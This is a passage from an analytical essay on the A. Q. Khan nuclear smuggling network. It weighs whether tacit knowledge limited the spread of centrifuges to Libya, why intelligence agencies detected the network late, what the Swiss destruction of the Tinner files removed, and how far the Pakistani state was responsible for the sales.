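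MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent them to some extent, not just copy them. When the paper appeared in 1995, the United States had stopped testing three years earlier, and the number of designers who had seen a full test could only fall. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

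The historical cases are less clear than they look. The Soviet Union built an entire nuclear industry during its four years, so that period does not show how long it takes to turn documents into a design. Livermore was trying new materials and techniques, which might have failed for experienced designers too. MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualification of their conclusion also matters, because the documents would survive and everyone would know that a bomb is possible.

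The argument is weaker for centrifuges than for bombs. Weapon designers can learn from only a few full tests, each of which other countries may detect, while centrifuge engineers can break rotors in a closed building for years. The skill is still tacit, but a patient government can acquire it by trial and error. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes weapons programmes in general fail more often, cost more and take longer, but rarely stops them.

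Tacit knowledge can also be built into a machine. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, laboratories needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they buy a machine. The network offered Libya something similar when it promised a complete plant.

### Libya as a test of the argument

Libya tried to obtain enrichment technology through a foreign expert, through documents and finally through finished machines. The expert, whom the IAEA does not name, spent about a decade there and never got a centrifuge to run, so hiring an expert is clearly not enough. But nobody outside the investigation knows whether he had ever built or run a centrifuge, and without that experience he would have had to learn the work along with the people he was teaching.

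Khan's drawings and some components arrived in January 1991, when the expert was still in Libya. For about a year the Libyans had both him and the drawings, but still no working machine. Libya blamed the UN embargo of 1992 for ending the deal, but the embargo cannot explain why it had failed to build one in the previous ten years. The Libyan official who met Khan in 1984 said Libya turned him down because it did not have the people to run such a programme.

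Libya had ready-made L-1 machines but still needed about 40 months, until October 2000, for its first successful test. Pakistan began without finished machines and first enriched uranium at Kahuta 28 months after Khan's return in December 1975. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan had more trained engineers, a larger budget and a government that feared India. Libya was also under the embargo until 1999, and the ban on flights may have made it harder to bring in advisers, although it did not keep the centrifuges out. Even so, it is hard to explain Libya's slowness without the shortage of skilled people.

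Another of Libya's nuclear purchases also suggests that drawings alone are not enough. In the mid-to-late 1980s an intermediary outside the Khan network sent Libya two boxes of microfiches with detailed designs for four facilities. One was a pilot plant that could have separated about 10 kg of plutonium a year, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. Libya says it never chose sites for the facilities, and inspectors found no trace of them. The designs lacked some core and sensitive parts, however, so a better-staffed country might also have failed to use them.

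### What the network could copy

The network's electronic files are the strongest evidence against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They covered centrifuges and, "more disturbing" to the IAEA, nuclear weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein attribute the network's success to its "virtual library" of centrifuge designs and detailed manufacturing manuals.

The manuals matter because they record some of what engineers had learned by practice. Lecture notes can also record part of what experts know. The weapon documents that Libya received included handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, apparently taken by people who worked for Khan. China seems to have sent teachers along with its design, and part of what they taught later reached Libya in these notes, without the teachers themselves.

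Two of the network's workshops show how much it could make from written instructions. SCOPE's machinists could work from drawings, with Urs Tinner's help, because the stationary aluminium parts were similar to their usual work. Tradefin could not make the steel rotors, although Meyer, unlike SCOPE's staff, knew he was supplying an enrichment plant.

Some of a broker's knowledge is also easy to copy, such as the lists of potential suppliers that North Korea probably received from the network. But a supplier's willingness to accept a false end-use certificate depends on knowing the buyer, and Khan's associates took years to build those relationships.

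| Knowledge | Could the network copy it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings and specifications | Yes | Khan's copied blueprints; the electronic files |
| How to make the simpler parts | Mostly | SCOPE's production for Libya |
| How to make the rotors | Not with documents alone | Tradefin's failure |
| How to make a centrifuge run reliably | No, but a state could learn it over several years | Libya's 40 months; more than ten years in Iran |
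| Names of suppliers | Yes | The lists that North Korea probably received |
| Suppliers' trust | No | The long relationships between Khan and his European associates |

Governments have tried to destroy the copies. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that his government had destroyed the files from the Tinner case, reportedly about 30,000 documents, to keep them from terrorists or an unauthorised state. This was sensible if they were the last set, but nobody could know whether other copies existed.

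The knowledge that could not be copied will disappear from the network as its members die or retire, even if governments do nothing. Khan and Friedrich Tinner both died in 2021, and Griffin had already retired when Coll interviewed him. But the engineers at Kahuta and Natanz have had decades of practice and are training their successors.

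## Late detection: suspecting, proving and acting

Governments first acted openly against the Khan network's exports in October 2003, sixteen years after its first sale to Iran. In the late 1980s no Western government seems to have suspected that Pakistan was selling centrifuges abroad. For most of the 1990s some governments suspected the sales but could not prove them. By 2000 American and British intelligence had good evidence of sales to Libya, but about three more years passed before anyone stopped a ship.

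These delays had different causes. Analysts overlooked the early sales because they thought of Pakistan as a buyer. Proving the sales required either inspectors at the customers' sites or informants among the sellers. The last three years of delay are the most disputed, because the two services had reasons to keep watching the network and the United States also wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

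### The warnings

Most of the entries below come from Albright and Hinderstein and from *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, a 2005 report by the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress.

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | Khan's interest in secret drawings, then Pakistani orders for centrifuge goods | Khan's Dutch employer and the Dutch security service | FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975; the Dutch understood how serious the case was only in 1979 |
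| Late 1980s | Articles by Khan in technical journals, which hinted that he would share sensitive information | Anyone who read them | Nothing |
| 1991 | A finding that Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, had obtained information from Pakistan on melting uranium | German intelligence | No known action against Khan |
| Early 1990s | Signs of Pakistani help for Iran's centrifuge programme | Western intelligence agencies | Little |
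| Mid-1990s | The Iraqi memorandum about Khan's 1990 offer | International inspectors | Iraq said it had received nothing |
| Mid-1990s onwards | About a dozen trips by Khan to North Korea | American intelligence | No known action at the time |
| 2000 | Shipments of centrifuge equipment to Libya | American and British intelligence | American officials raised suspicions about Khan's laboratory with Pakistan, which retired him in March 2001 |
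| Mid-2002 | Clear evidence that North Korea was acquiring equipment for a centrifuge plant | The CIA | American diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002 |
| 2003 | Particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran | The IAEA | Its board asked all countries for help in September, and the agency wrote to Pakistan that autumn |

The warnings of the 1970s concerned what Khan was buying, and governments responded to that. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because it had discovered the country's secret enrichment programme. After that, analysts who saw Khan order more components than Pakistan needed could easily have concluded that Pakistan was planning a larger plant.

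The German finding of 1991 is difficult to assess. Iraqi officials treated Khan's offer of October 1990 as a possible trap, which they would have had less reason to do if Iraq had already received Pakistani information in the late 1980s. But the finding also named Iran, which had in fact bought centrifuge drawings from the network in 1987. The finding might have prompted a closer look at Pakistan's exports.

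Each customer's behaviour also had a more familiar explanation. Russia was completing Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, so American analysts looking for foreign help with Iran's enrichment focused on Russian scientists. Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea, and Khan's laboratory worked on missiles as well as centrifuges, so his visits there did not prove that he was selling nuclear technology. Libya seemed too disorganised to matter. The Silberman–Robb commission, which President Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, found in *Case Study: Libya* (2005) that before 1999 analysts had generally viewed the country as "an inept bungler".

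The CIA's public reports to Congress show the same assumptions. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology* (2001), which covers the first half of 2000, lists Pakistan among the countries acquiring weapons technology, and Russia, North Korea, China and Western nations as key suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service, this edition was also the first to mention Pakistan as a potential new supplier, and the reports did not name Khan until after his exposure. His absence from the reports after 2000 is weak evidence that the CIA was unaware of his activities, because it would not have revealed a secret operation in a public document. His absence in the 1990s is stronger evidence, since the commission had access to secret estimates and found that analysts had underestimated Libya too.

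One warning was public. In 2000, members of Khan's laboratory handed out brochures at an arms conference, and one ten-page catalogue offered nearly everything needed for an enrichment plant, according to the defence publisher *Jane's* (2004). The catalogue should have ended any belief that the laboratory only bought equipment, although it did not show that anyone had bought the goods on offer, and many of them, such as vacuum pumps and valves, have ordinary uses.

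### From suspicion to proof

The most useful physical evidence came from Iran. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and analyse the dust, and even a microscopic particle of uranium shows roughly how highly enriched it is. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which denied having produced any. Iran could either admit making the material, which would mean it was much closer to a bomb than anyone had thought, or blame the particles on second-hand centrifuge parts and have to say where the parts came from. It chose the second explanation, and the inquiry led to Pakistan.

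This method worked only because inspectors could reach the equipment, and they had not known where to look until an Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. Tracing the particles to their source also required the supplier's help. Some of Libya's L-1 components carried similar contamination. In August 2004 the IAEA reported that the state where most of these components had probably originated had taken its own samples and shared the results. The agency said it could finish its investigation only by taking samples there itself. It did not name the state, but most of Libya's L-1 components came from Pakistan.

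Earlier evidence had been easier to dismiss. The Iraqi memorandum recorded a middleman's promises, and no delivery followed. In 2000 American officials went to Pakistan with suspicions about scientists at Khan's laboratory, but President Musharraf later said their information was too vague for him to act on. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Americans were also unsure in public. Shortly after Khan's retirement, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the *Financial Times* that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency could be spreading nuclear technology, including to North Korea. Weeks later another American official said that the remark had caused confusion and that the cooperation with North Korea involved only missiles.

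### Informants inside the network

By early 2000 British intelligence knew that Khan was discussing nuclear sales with "countries of concern" and was at the centre of an international network, according to the Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 Iraq war. Tim Dowse, a British official, told the inquiry that by 2001 the government was receiving information about Khan's covert offers to several countries, "notably Libya". He thought the international rules had delayed proliferation but were not enough to stop it. Lord Wilson, then Britain's most senior civil servant, called Khan's activities one of the most chilling developments of his time in office.

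The American Silberman–Robb commission concluded that penetrating the network had been critical to understanding Libya's programme. Information from 2000 showed that the network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya, and American intelligence later learned that it had also supplied Libya's weapon design. The commission gave no date for this discovery, so nobody outside government can tell whether the CIA knew about the design in time to stop the transfer. It left the methods in the classified version of its report.

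The best-known informants are Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Andreas Müller, a Swiss magistrate who investigated them, reported at the end of 2010 that they had worked for the CIA from at least 2000 until Khan's fall, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. The article was sympathetic to Khan and used the finding to argue that he had never really had a network. But a 2011 Los Angeles Times article also linked the family to the CIA. It cited confidential documents showing that the agency had paid them huge sums, and a Swiss parliamentary report on plans to prosecute six CIA officers for recruiting the Tinners and improperly searching their homes and offices. Urs Tinner said in 2009 that he had helped to end Libya's programme.

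These accounts leave little doubt that the Tinners cooperated, but they do not establish what each man told the CIA, when, or how much he held back. If Müller's dates are right, Urs Tinner was already a CIA source when he arrived at SCOPE in April 2002. In that case, his habit of collecting the drawings and the missing hard disk may reflect an effort to gather evidence as well as to hide it. The CIA could also have known about Libya's largest known parts order almost from the start of production.

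### The seizure of the *BBC China*

President Bush said in a speech on 11 February 2004 that American and British intelligence had identified a shipment of parts from the Malaysian factory, followed it to Dubai and watched the network move it to the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the German and Italian authorities stopped it and found containers of centrifuge parts that its papers described as used machine parts.

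They missed the Turkish-made parts on the same ship. Albright and Hinderstein use this mistake to show how much such seizures depend on intelligence that may be incomplete. The services had followed the parts from Malaysia, where one of the Tinners had worked, but they seem to have known much less about the Turkish workshops.

The seizure embarrassed Libya during secret negotiations. CIA officers and British officials had been meeting Libyan representatives in London for several months, according to The Washington Times (2004). Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had met American and British officials in May 2003, and a team from the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had first visited Libya that autumn. The seizure came before a planned second visit.

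People have explained Gaddafi's decision in ways that favour their own side. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, credited Bush's threats. The British review led by Lord Butler thought the Iraq war had probably sped up a process already under way. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* gives former CIA officer James Lawler's account that the seizure forced Libya to admit its programme. The Silberman–Robb commission also called the seized parts a critical factor, but added that Libya's lack of progress towards a weapon may have contributed. The order of events suggests that the seizure played a limited role. Gaddafi was already negotiating, so it cannot explain why he started, but it would have made it very hard for him to settle while keeping the centrifuges secret.

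### What the two inquiries concluded

Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2004. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), The Independent's edited text of his report, calls the exposure and dismantling of Khan's network "a remarkable tribute to the work of the intelligence agencies". Butler's committee considered its four cases (Khan, Libya, Iran and North Korea) successes to varying degrees. It admitted that this was partly inevitable, because it had chosen cases where intelligence had helped to expose the activity and which it could therefore discuss. When Butler presented the report, he repeated that these chapters covered only material he could publish, according to a transcript from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

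An article in a CIA journal notes that the Butler review produced fewer calls for reform in Britain than the Senate's report on Iraq did in the United States. It suggests one reason may have been that Butler set the failure over Iraq beside several cases the agencies had handled well.

The Silberman–Robb commission also called Libya mostly an intelligence success, because American intelligence had known fairly accurately what equipment Libya possessed. But American analysts had badly misjudged what Libya could do with it. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, after learning of the foreign help, they brought the date forward to 2007. In 2004, after inspectors had seen the programme, analysts acknowledged in a new estimate that 2007 had been unrealistic.

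The commission blamed analysts for equating purchases with capability, a habit it had also found in the intelligence on Iraq. Intelligence officers had collected a great deal about purchases but much less about whether Libyan engineers could assemble and run what arrived. Many analysts also lacked training in what a country needs to build a weapon. Analysts estimated when Libya "could" finish a warhead but not how likely that was, so an official might have mistaken the worst case for a forecast. In the 1990s, the opposite mistake had protected Khan. Analysts dismissed Libya because its engineers were weak and overlooked the possibility that it would buy a complete plant.

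Albright and Hinderstein reached a much harsher verdict than Butler. They wrote that the most disturbing thing about the network was how poorly the non-proliferation system had exposed and stopped it, and that the United States and its allies had failed to act on many hints. The two verdicts largely concern different periods. Butler praised an operation that began to produce results around 2000, after the network had served Iran, its most important customer.

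### Whether to keep watching

Once an agency has sources inside a smuggling network, it has to decide how long to let the trade continue. Stopping a shipment in 2000 would have deprived Khan's network of some goods, but it would also have warned members that someone was talking, and they could then have switched to another workshop. To stop the trade for good, governments needed to identify the central figures, suppliers and customers, and to have evidence that would persuade other governments to make arrests.

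Pakistan's conduct partly supports this argument. After the vague approach of 2000, Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory but made him an adviser with cabinet rank and let him keep travelling. In October 2003 Armitage and a colleague gave Musharraf much more detailed evidence. An unnamed Pakistani official said the Americans knew Khan's movements so well that they might have planted a tracking device on him. Pakistan detained its first scientist the following month, although by then the IAEA's inquiry in Iran was also putting pressure on it. Early in 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told Musharraf that Washington would make its information public within weeks, and Khan was soon in custody.

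The harm done by waiting depends on what the network delivered in the meantime. Libya's uranium hexafluoride, many of its L-2 components and the weapon documents arrived between 2000 and the seizure. Inspectors later removed or accounted for the hardware, but could not do the same for copies of the documents. Nothing published so far shows whether the CIA knew before late 2001 that the network held weapon designs. If it did, letting the network continue was a serious gamble.

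Waiting was riskier than it looks in hindsight. Libya never came close to a bomb, but American officials did not know this at the time. In 2001 they estimated that Libya could have a bomb in as little as six years, and they then let about two of those years pass before the seizure. Either they privately doubted their own estimate, or they accepted a large risk to get better information.

Agencies can reduce that risk by making the goods harmless, as American officials did with the switches that Asher Karni bought for Pakistan. The shipment's tracking number then showed who collected it in Islamabad. According to the Congressional Research Service, Karni did not know that American agencies were monitoring him until they arrested him in Denver in January 2004. The operation identified the real buyer at almost no risk. Making the goods harmless would have been harder with a million centrifuge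 parts from several countries, and agencies cannot do it with a drawing that the recipient can check against others.

The two services also missed the Turkish container, despite having had sources inside the network for about three years. The seizure of the *BBC China* probably came too late to keep Libya's weapon documents from being copied, and Albright and Hinderstein add that early publicity about the ship may have led some members of the network to destroy evidence. A better compromise would have been to stop the network once it began to handle weapon designs, even if that meant losing some of the suppliers.

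### The Tinners' files

Relying on informants also made it harder to prosecute them. The Swiss authorities were investigating the Tinners and had seized their papers, including nuclear weapon plans that had come through Khan's network. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to destroy all the seized material. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, examined the decision in *Fall Tinner* (2009).

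The Swiss justice ministry had known about the weapon plans since July 2006, but the Federal Council did not consider the risk they posed until sixteen months later. It then used its emergency powers to order the files destroyed. The committee found that there was no specific threat at that point and noted that the government could have improved the security around the plans. Officials had also failed to separate the plans from the other evidence in time, so the government destroyed all of it in February 2008. The committee first learned of the decision that month, by asking the ministry.

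Instead of destroying the plans, Switzerland could have handed them to a state entitled to possess nuclear weapons, as the United States had suggested. Swiss prosecutors could then have continued to consult them. The Federal Council never discussed this offer. The committee concluded that destroying all the evidence was disproportionate. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), a statement from the justice ministry (EJPD), the government replied that the committee's own facts confirmed that the government had acted within the law.

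The motive for destroying the evidence remains disputed. American officials argued that it would protect intelligence operations and keep the plans from terrorists. The Los Angeles Times article argues that the CIA wanted to hide its payments, protect its officers from prosecution, and conceal how many nuclear secrets the network had put on the market. The American offer to store the weapon plans fits the official explanation better, but it did not cover the rest of the papers, which were more likely to mention the CIA. Hans Hirter reports in a chronicle of Swiss politics that the justice minister said the investigators' own files had survived.

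The government had expected the case to collapse, but prosecutors continued. When the magistrate asked the federal police to help him find copies of the destroyed documents, their director forbade it, and the Federal Council supported the director. The committee thought the magistrate had a legal right to that help. Whatever the motive, the destruction removed evidence that might have shown what the Tinners sold, and to whom, while they were working for the CIA.

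### American priorities in Pakistan

The policy behind the April 1979 aid cut lasted less than a year. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly advised him that "our security policy cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the nuclear sanctions for six years and began to fund a $3.2 billion aid programme. Pakistan kept working on its bomb, and companies connected with the country were caught trying to export nuclear-related goods illegally from the United States.

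In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so, in increasingly cautious terms, until 1990. By then Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and President George H. W. Bush said he could no longer certify it. Most economic aid and all military aid stopped. The American conditions had concerned Pakistan's own bomb and did not cover Khan's sales to others, although his first sale to Iran took place while Pakistan was still receiving aid.

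Albright and Hinderstein blame the United States for putting other priorities ahead of stopping Khan in both the 1980s and the 1990s. The charge is much stronger for the 1980s. From 1990 until September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan little aid and did not need its help in a war, yet it still did little about the suspected help to Iran. Weak evidence and analysts' attention to Russia explain this inaction better. The aid cut may have reduced American influence, since Washington had less to withhold. It could still offer to lift the remaining sanctions, and a later press report suggested that Musharraf retired Khan in 2001 partly because he wanted them lifted.

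The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Pakistan essential again to the United States, which later planned a five-year, $3 billion aid package. Armitage did not give Musharraf a detailed presentation until more than two years after the attacks. The delay is equally consistent with an agency still collecting evidence and a government unwilling to offend an ally.

American conduct after the network's exposure helps to tell them apart, because there was then much less to gain from secrecy. In the Karni case, the State Department reportedly blocked a request by the US commerce and homeland security departments to send investigators to Pakistan. That case concerned Pakistan's own purchases, on which American officials expected no cooperation anyway, so Khan's sales to other countries are a better test. There too, the United States largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence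 officers question him, although it was still looking for his suppliers and customers. In 2005 the administration asked Congress for another $698 million in aid to Pakistan for the following year, without making it conditional on access to Khan.

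## A rogue scientist or a state's policy: Pakistan's responsibility

Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan, so the public record of who approved his sales consists mainly of statements by people with something to hide. That record is consistent with three explanations. The sales may have been a private criminal business that Khan and his brokers ran for profit and concealed from the Pakistani government. They may have come from a laboratory the government did not control, where officials gave Khan money, aircraft and secrecy for Pakistan's own bomb and did not check what else he did with them. Or they may have been state policy, with leaders using a scientist and foreign brokers so that they could deny involvement.

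The descriptions overlap, because a private business is easier to run from an unsupervised laboratory. Joshua Pollack suggests a mixed case, "the coalition of the corrupt", in *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A scientist who wanted to sell could have made private deals with officers who controlled access to the technology. Those officers would have known about the sales but would not have been carrying out government policy.

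### Khan's changing testimony

Khan is the main witness both for and against official involvement. Many of his papers reached the public through Simon Henderson, a British former journalist with whom he corresponded.

| Date | What Khan said | His situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2003 | In a letter to his wife, he blamed generals for the dealings with Iran and North Korea | He expected the government to move against him |
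| Early 2004 | In a 13-page statement, he described the dealings as mostly a matter of foreign policy | Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, was questioning him |
| 4 February 2004 | On television, he said that he had initiated the sales and no official had authorised them | He was under house arrest, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day |
| 2008 | He withdrew the confession and accused Musharraf, the army and the ISI | Musharraf was losing power |
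| March 2010 | He called a *Washington Post* article based on his own papers a "pack of lies" | The government was asking a court to stop him from talking to foreign media |
| 2012 | He said he had acted on the government's orders | He was free to give interviews, within limits |

Khan's televised confession is poor evidence of whether the state authorised the transfers. He named no customer, payment or date, and said that his subordinates had followed his instructions and that he had acted "in good faith but on errors of judgment" (IRNA's *Text of Pak N-Scientist Qadeer Khan's statement* (2004)). The day before, an Islamist party leader had claimed that Khan denied confessing and said that top army officials, including Musharraf, knew of the transfers (Los Angeles Times (2004)). Khan later said that the army's nuclear security agency had written the text and that he had refused to read it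 until it included the words about good faith (Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012)).

The letter has the opposite weakness, since Khan's authorship is settled but the truth of its contents is not. He confirmed in 2009 that he had written it, and said that government agents had taken a copy from his daughter's baggage (Gulf News' *Khan affirms story on nuclear dealings*). He wrote it as insurance and told his wife to pass the details to journalists if the government "plays any mischief with me".

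In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis tested one claim from Khan's 13-page statement. Khan had repeated a North Korean official's assertion that Russia gave North Korea 200 kg of plutonium in the mid-1950s. That would have been about two-thirds of what the Soviet Union separated in 1955, and histories based on Soviet archives contain no hint of it. Lewis concluded that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame, in this case that North Korea had the bomb before he helped.

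Musharraf gave a simpler account. He told CBS News that Khan was motivated by "ego, satisfaction and money", and described him as a lone wolf who needed no official help. In his memoir he wrote that Pakistani agents had intercepted a letter in which Khan advised friends in Iran to name dead people to the inspectors, as he was doing in Pakistan (Dawn). This fits the letter to Khan's wife, which says that a general who died in 2003 passed on Iran's request. But Musharraf had his own reasons to discredit Khan. He said that he first learned of the sales from the American government in 2003, although he had removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001 after American officials raised their suspicions. Husain Haqqani, later Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, called this explanation "incredible", according to The Washington Times (2010).

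### How the laboratory escaped supervision

Khan had his own laboratory partly because he could not work under anyone else. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, under Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), was already working on the bomb when he returned to Pakistan. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) describes how A. Q. Khan obtained a separate complex for enrichment, and how General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler until 1988, then played the two men against each other. The two organisations also competed over missiles, with the commission working on solid-fuelled ones and Khan on liquid-fuelled ones.

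The arrangement produced a bomb quickly, but it left Khan almost without supervision. Clary's *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (2004) explains how the checks failed. Four Pakistani agencies screened people entering the nuclear establishment, but only their own organisations screened the top officials, so Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The officers who oversaw security at the laboratory were close to retirement and hoped for jobs afterwards, so they had reason not to annoy him. He could order aircraft and get containers through customs because he had a record of delivering what Pakistan wanted.

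Soon after Musharraf took power in 1999, the National Accountability Bureau, an anti-corruption agency, compiled a dossier on Khan's wealth, listing several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. The bureau suspected him of taking kickbacks and skimming money from oversized orders. Musharraf let Khan's contract lapse instead of confronting a national hero. The dossier supports the description of the network as a private business, but it also shows that the government had some warning by 2001.

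The nuclear tests of May 1998 show that Khan's independence had limits. Khan's laboratory and the commission both asked to carry them out, and the commission promised to be ready in ten days. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister mocking the commission's staff as "carpenters and blacksmiths". The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, chose the commission anyway and allowed Khan and a few colleagues to take part. Khan later accused Karamat of taking North Korean money. He also implicated a second officer, Zulfiqar Khan, who apparently headed the military's nuclear cell at the time of the tests. Khan therefore had a grudge that could explain a false accusation, though the accusation may still be true.

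### Who approved the sales to each customer

The evidence of official approval is strongest for North Korea, weak for Iran and almost absent for Libya.

In *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, which Fox News published, Khan wrote that General Imtiaz Ali, defence adviser to Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, had asked him and a colleague to give the Iranians drawings, components and suppliers' addresses. He thought Bhutto and General Aslam Beg had "probably" approved. But Iran made its first purchase in 1987, when Zia was still in power, and Bhutto became prime minister and Beg army chief only in 1988. In *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, Albright and Brannan think Khan played down a 1987 meeting in Dubai because he was probably heavily involved in it.

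They also doubt his claim that Beg promised Iran a few finished nuclear weapons in 1989 or 1990, in return for ten years of Pakistan's defence budget. Pakistan had little weapons-grade uranium at the time, and the *Washington Post* could not confirm the deal. Beg denied it.

Two other accounts implicating Beg do not rely on Khan's word. Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, an aide to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, said that Beg approached him in 1991 with a proposal to sell nuclear technology to Iran. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, said Beg told him that year of an understanding with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, under which Iran would provide weapons and oil. If they are right, Beg wanted such a sale while he was army chief, but he was still seeking support for it in 1991, so it was presumably not yet government policy. Iran says it did not ask the network for help between 1987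 and 1993.

Khan says that in 1996 Pakistan was late in paying for North Korean missiles, and that Karamat asked for money for secret army funds before he would release the payment. North Korea's representative in Islamabad gave Khan $500,000 and then offered another $2.5 million in exchange for help with enrichment. Khan says he delivered all the money to Karamat in cash, in a canvas bag and three cartons, one with fruit on top.

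Khan supported this story with a letter dated 15 July 1998, apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's arms procurement. Jon wrote that one Pakistani officer had received $3 million and another $500,000 and three sets of diamonds and rubies. He asked Khan to send "the agreed documents, components" home on the plane that brought missile components to Pakistan. The *Washington Post* published the story in 2011, and NK Econ Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* reproduces the article. Both officers called the letter a fabrication, and Pakistani officials said they had found no trace of the money in Karamat's accounts. American officials thought the signature looked authentic. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, said the letter resembled other North Korean notes and that senior Pakistanis had told him similar stories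 of payments.

An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) also judged the letter genuine, because parts of it hurt Khan's case. It shows him personally organising the shipments and portrays the ISI as obstructing his trade and even trying to kill the North Korean representative. The specialist read the gems as a sign of bribery, since governments do not usually pay each other in rubies. The amounts also suggest bribery. Pakistan's defence budget was nearly $3 billion in 1997, about a thousand times the $3 million payment, which could have corrupted a general but would hardly have mattered to the state.

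It is harder to tell whether the state also wanted the exchange. Clary doubts that Pakistan would have traded centrifuges for missiles in 1997, because by then it had better, solid-fuelled missiles from China. But those missiles belonged to the rival commission's programme, and Khan's laboratory still needed North Korea's liquid-fuelled technology. The trade could have made sense for the laboratory even if it made little sense for Pakistan. Pakistan has also admitted that technical help to North Korea continued after Musharraf became army chief.

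Even Khan gave no detailed account of official orders to supply Libya. In his written statement he suggested that any papers there with his name on them must have come from Tahir, another broker or his old suppliers. Clary sees no strategic reason for Pakistan to arm Libya, and he thinks the estimated payments of $50 million to $100 million were far too small to justify the risk. By comparison, Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for about 40 missiles. The use of workshops abroad also suggests that the network was hiding the work from Pakistan itself. Albright told Playboy that somebody would have noticed if Khan's laboratory had tried to make 10,000 P-2 centrifuges.

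The flights from Pakistan to Libya that Tahir described do not fit a purely private sale. The transfer of the weapon design, which reached Libya in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner, does not fit one either, because Pakistan should have guarded the design as closely as anything it had. The flights and the transfer are evidence of weak supervision, but they do not show that a leader approved.

### What Clary and later writers concluded

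In 2004 Clary found that neither a state policy nor a lone scientist fitted all the evidence. A year later he had new information on how Pakistan had managed its laboratories. His master's-level thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005), argues that Khan was "largely a rogue actor" whose business grew out of part of the state's procurement network of the 1970s and 1980s.

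Clary also argued that for the Pakistani state the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small" (Dawn). This argument from motive assumes that leaders weighed the risks sensibly. One of Clary's two thesis advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had headed the arms control directorate of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. That may explain why the thesis is so well informed about the laboratories, but the adviser also came from the institution whose innocence was in question.

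Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official who worked on the International Institute for Strategic Studies' 2007 dossier on the network, thought Khan was both a state agent and a businessman, to a degree that varied with the deal. His buying for Pakistan was authorised state business, but over time the enterprise became largely private and criminal. This account fits the differences between the three customers better than any single label, though it leaves open who knew about each sale.

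### The refusal to let foreigners question him

By 2007 only Pakistan's military had questioned Khan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*. Instead of access to him, foreign intelligence agencies received an ISI report that contained nothing about China or North Korea, according to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*. American officials looked into the reports about Karamat, whom Musharraf had appointed ambassador to Washington, but ended their inquiry without a result, partly because they could not talk to Khan.

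Pakistan would have refused to let foreign investigators question Khan even if it had known nothing of his sales, so the refusal is not necessarily an admission. Khan knew the country's own weapons programme in detail. He also wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and 50 kg of enriched uranium, and that Pakistan had built a centrifuge plant in China in return. The silence about North Korea is harder to excuse, because Khan had reportedly already signed a statement accepting responsibility for sending centrifuges there. That omission protected the army's missile trade, if not the officers themselves.

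### Why the answer matters for controls

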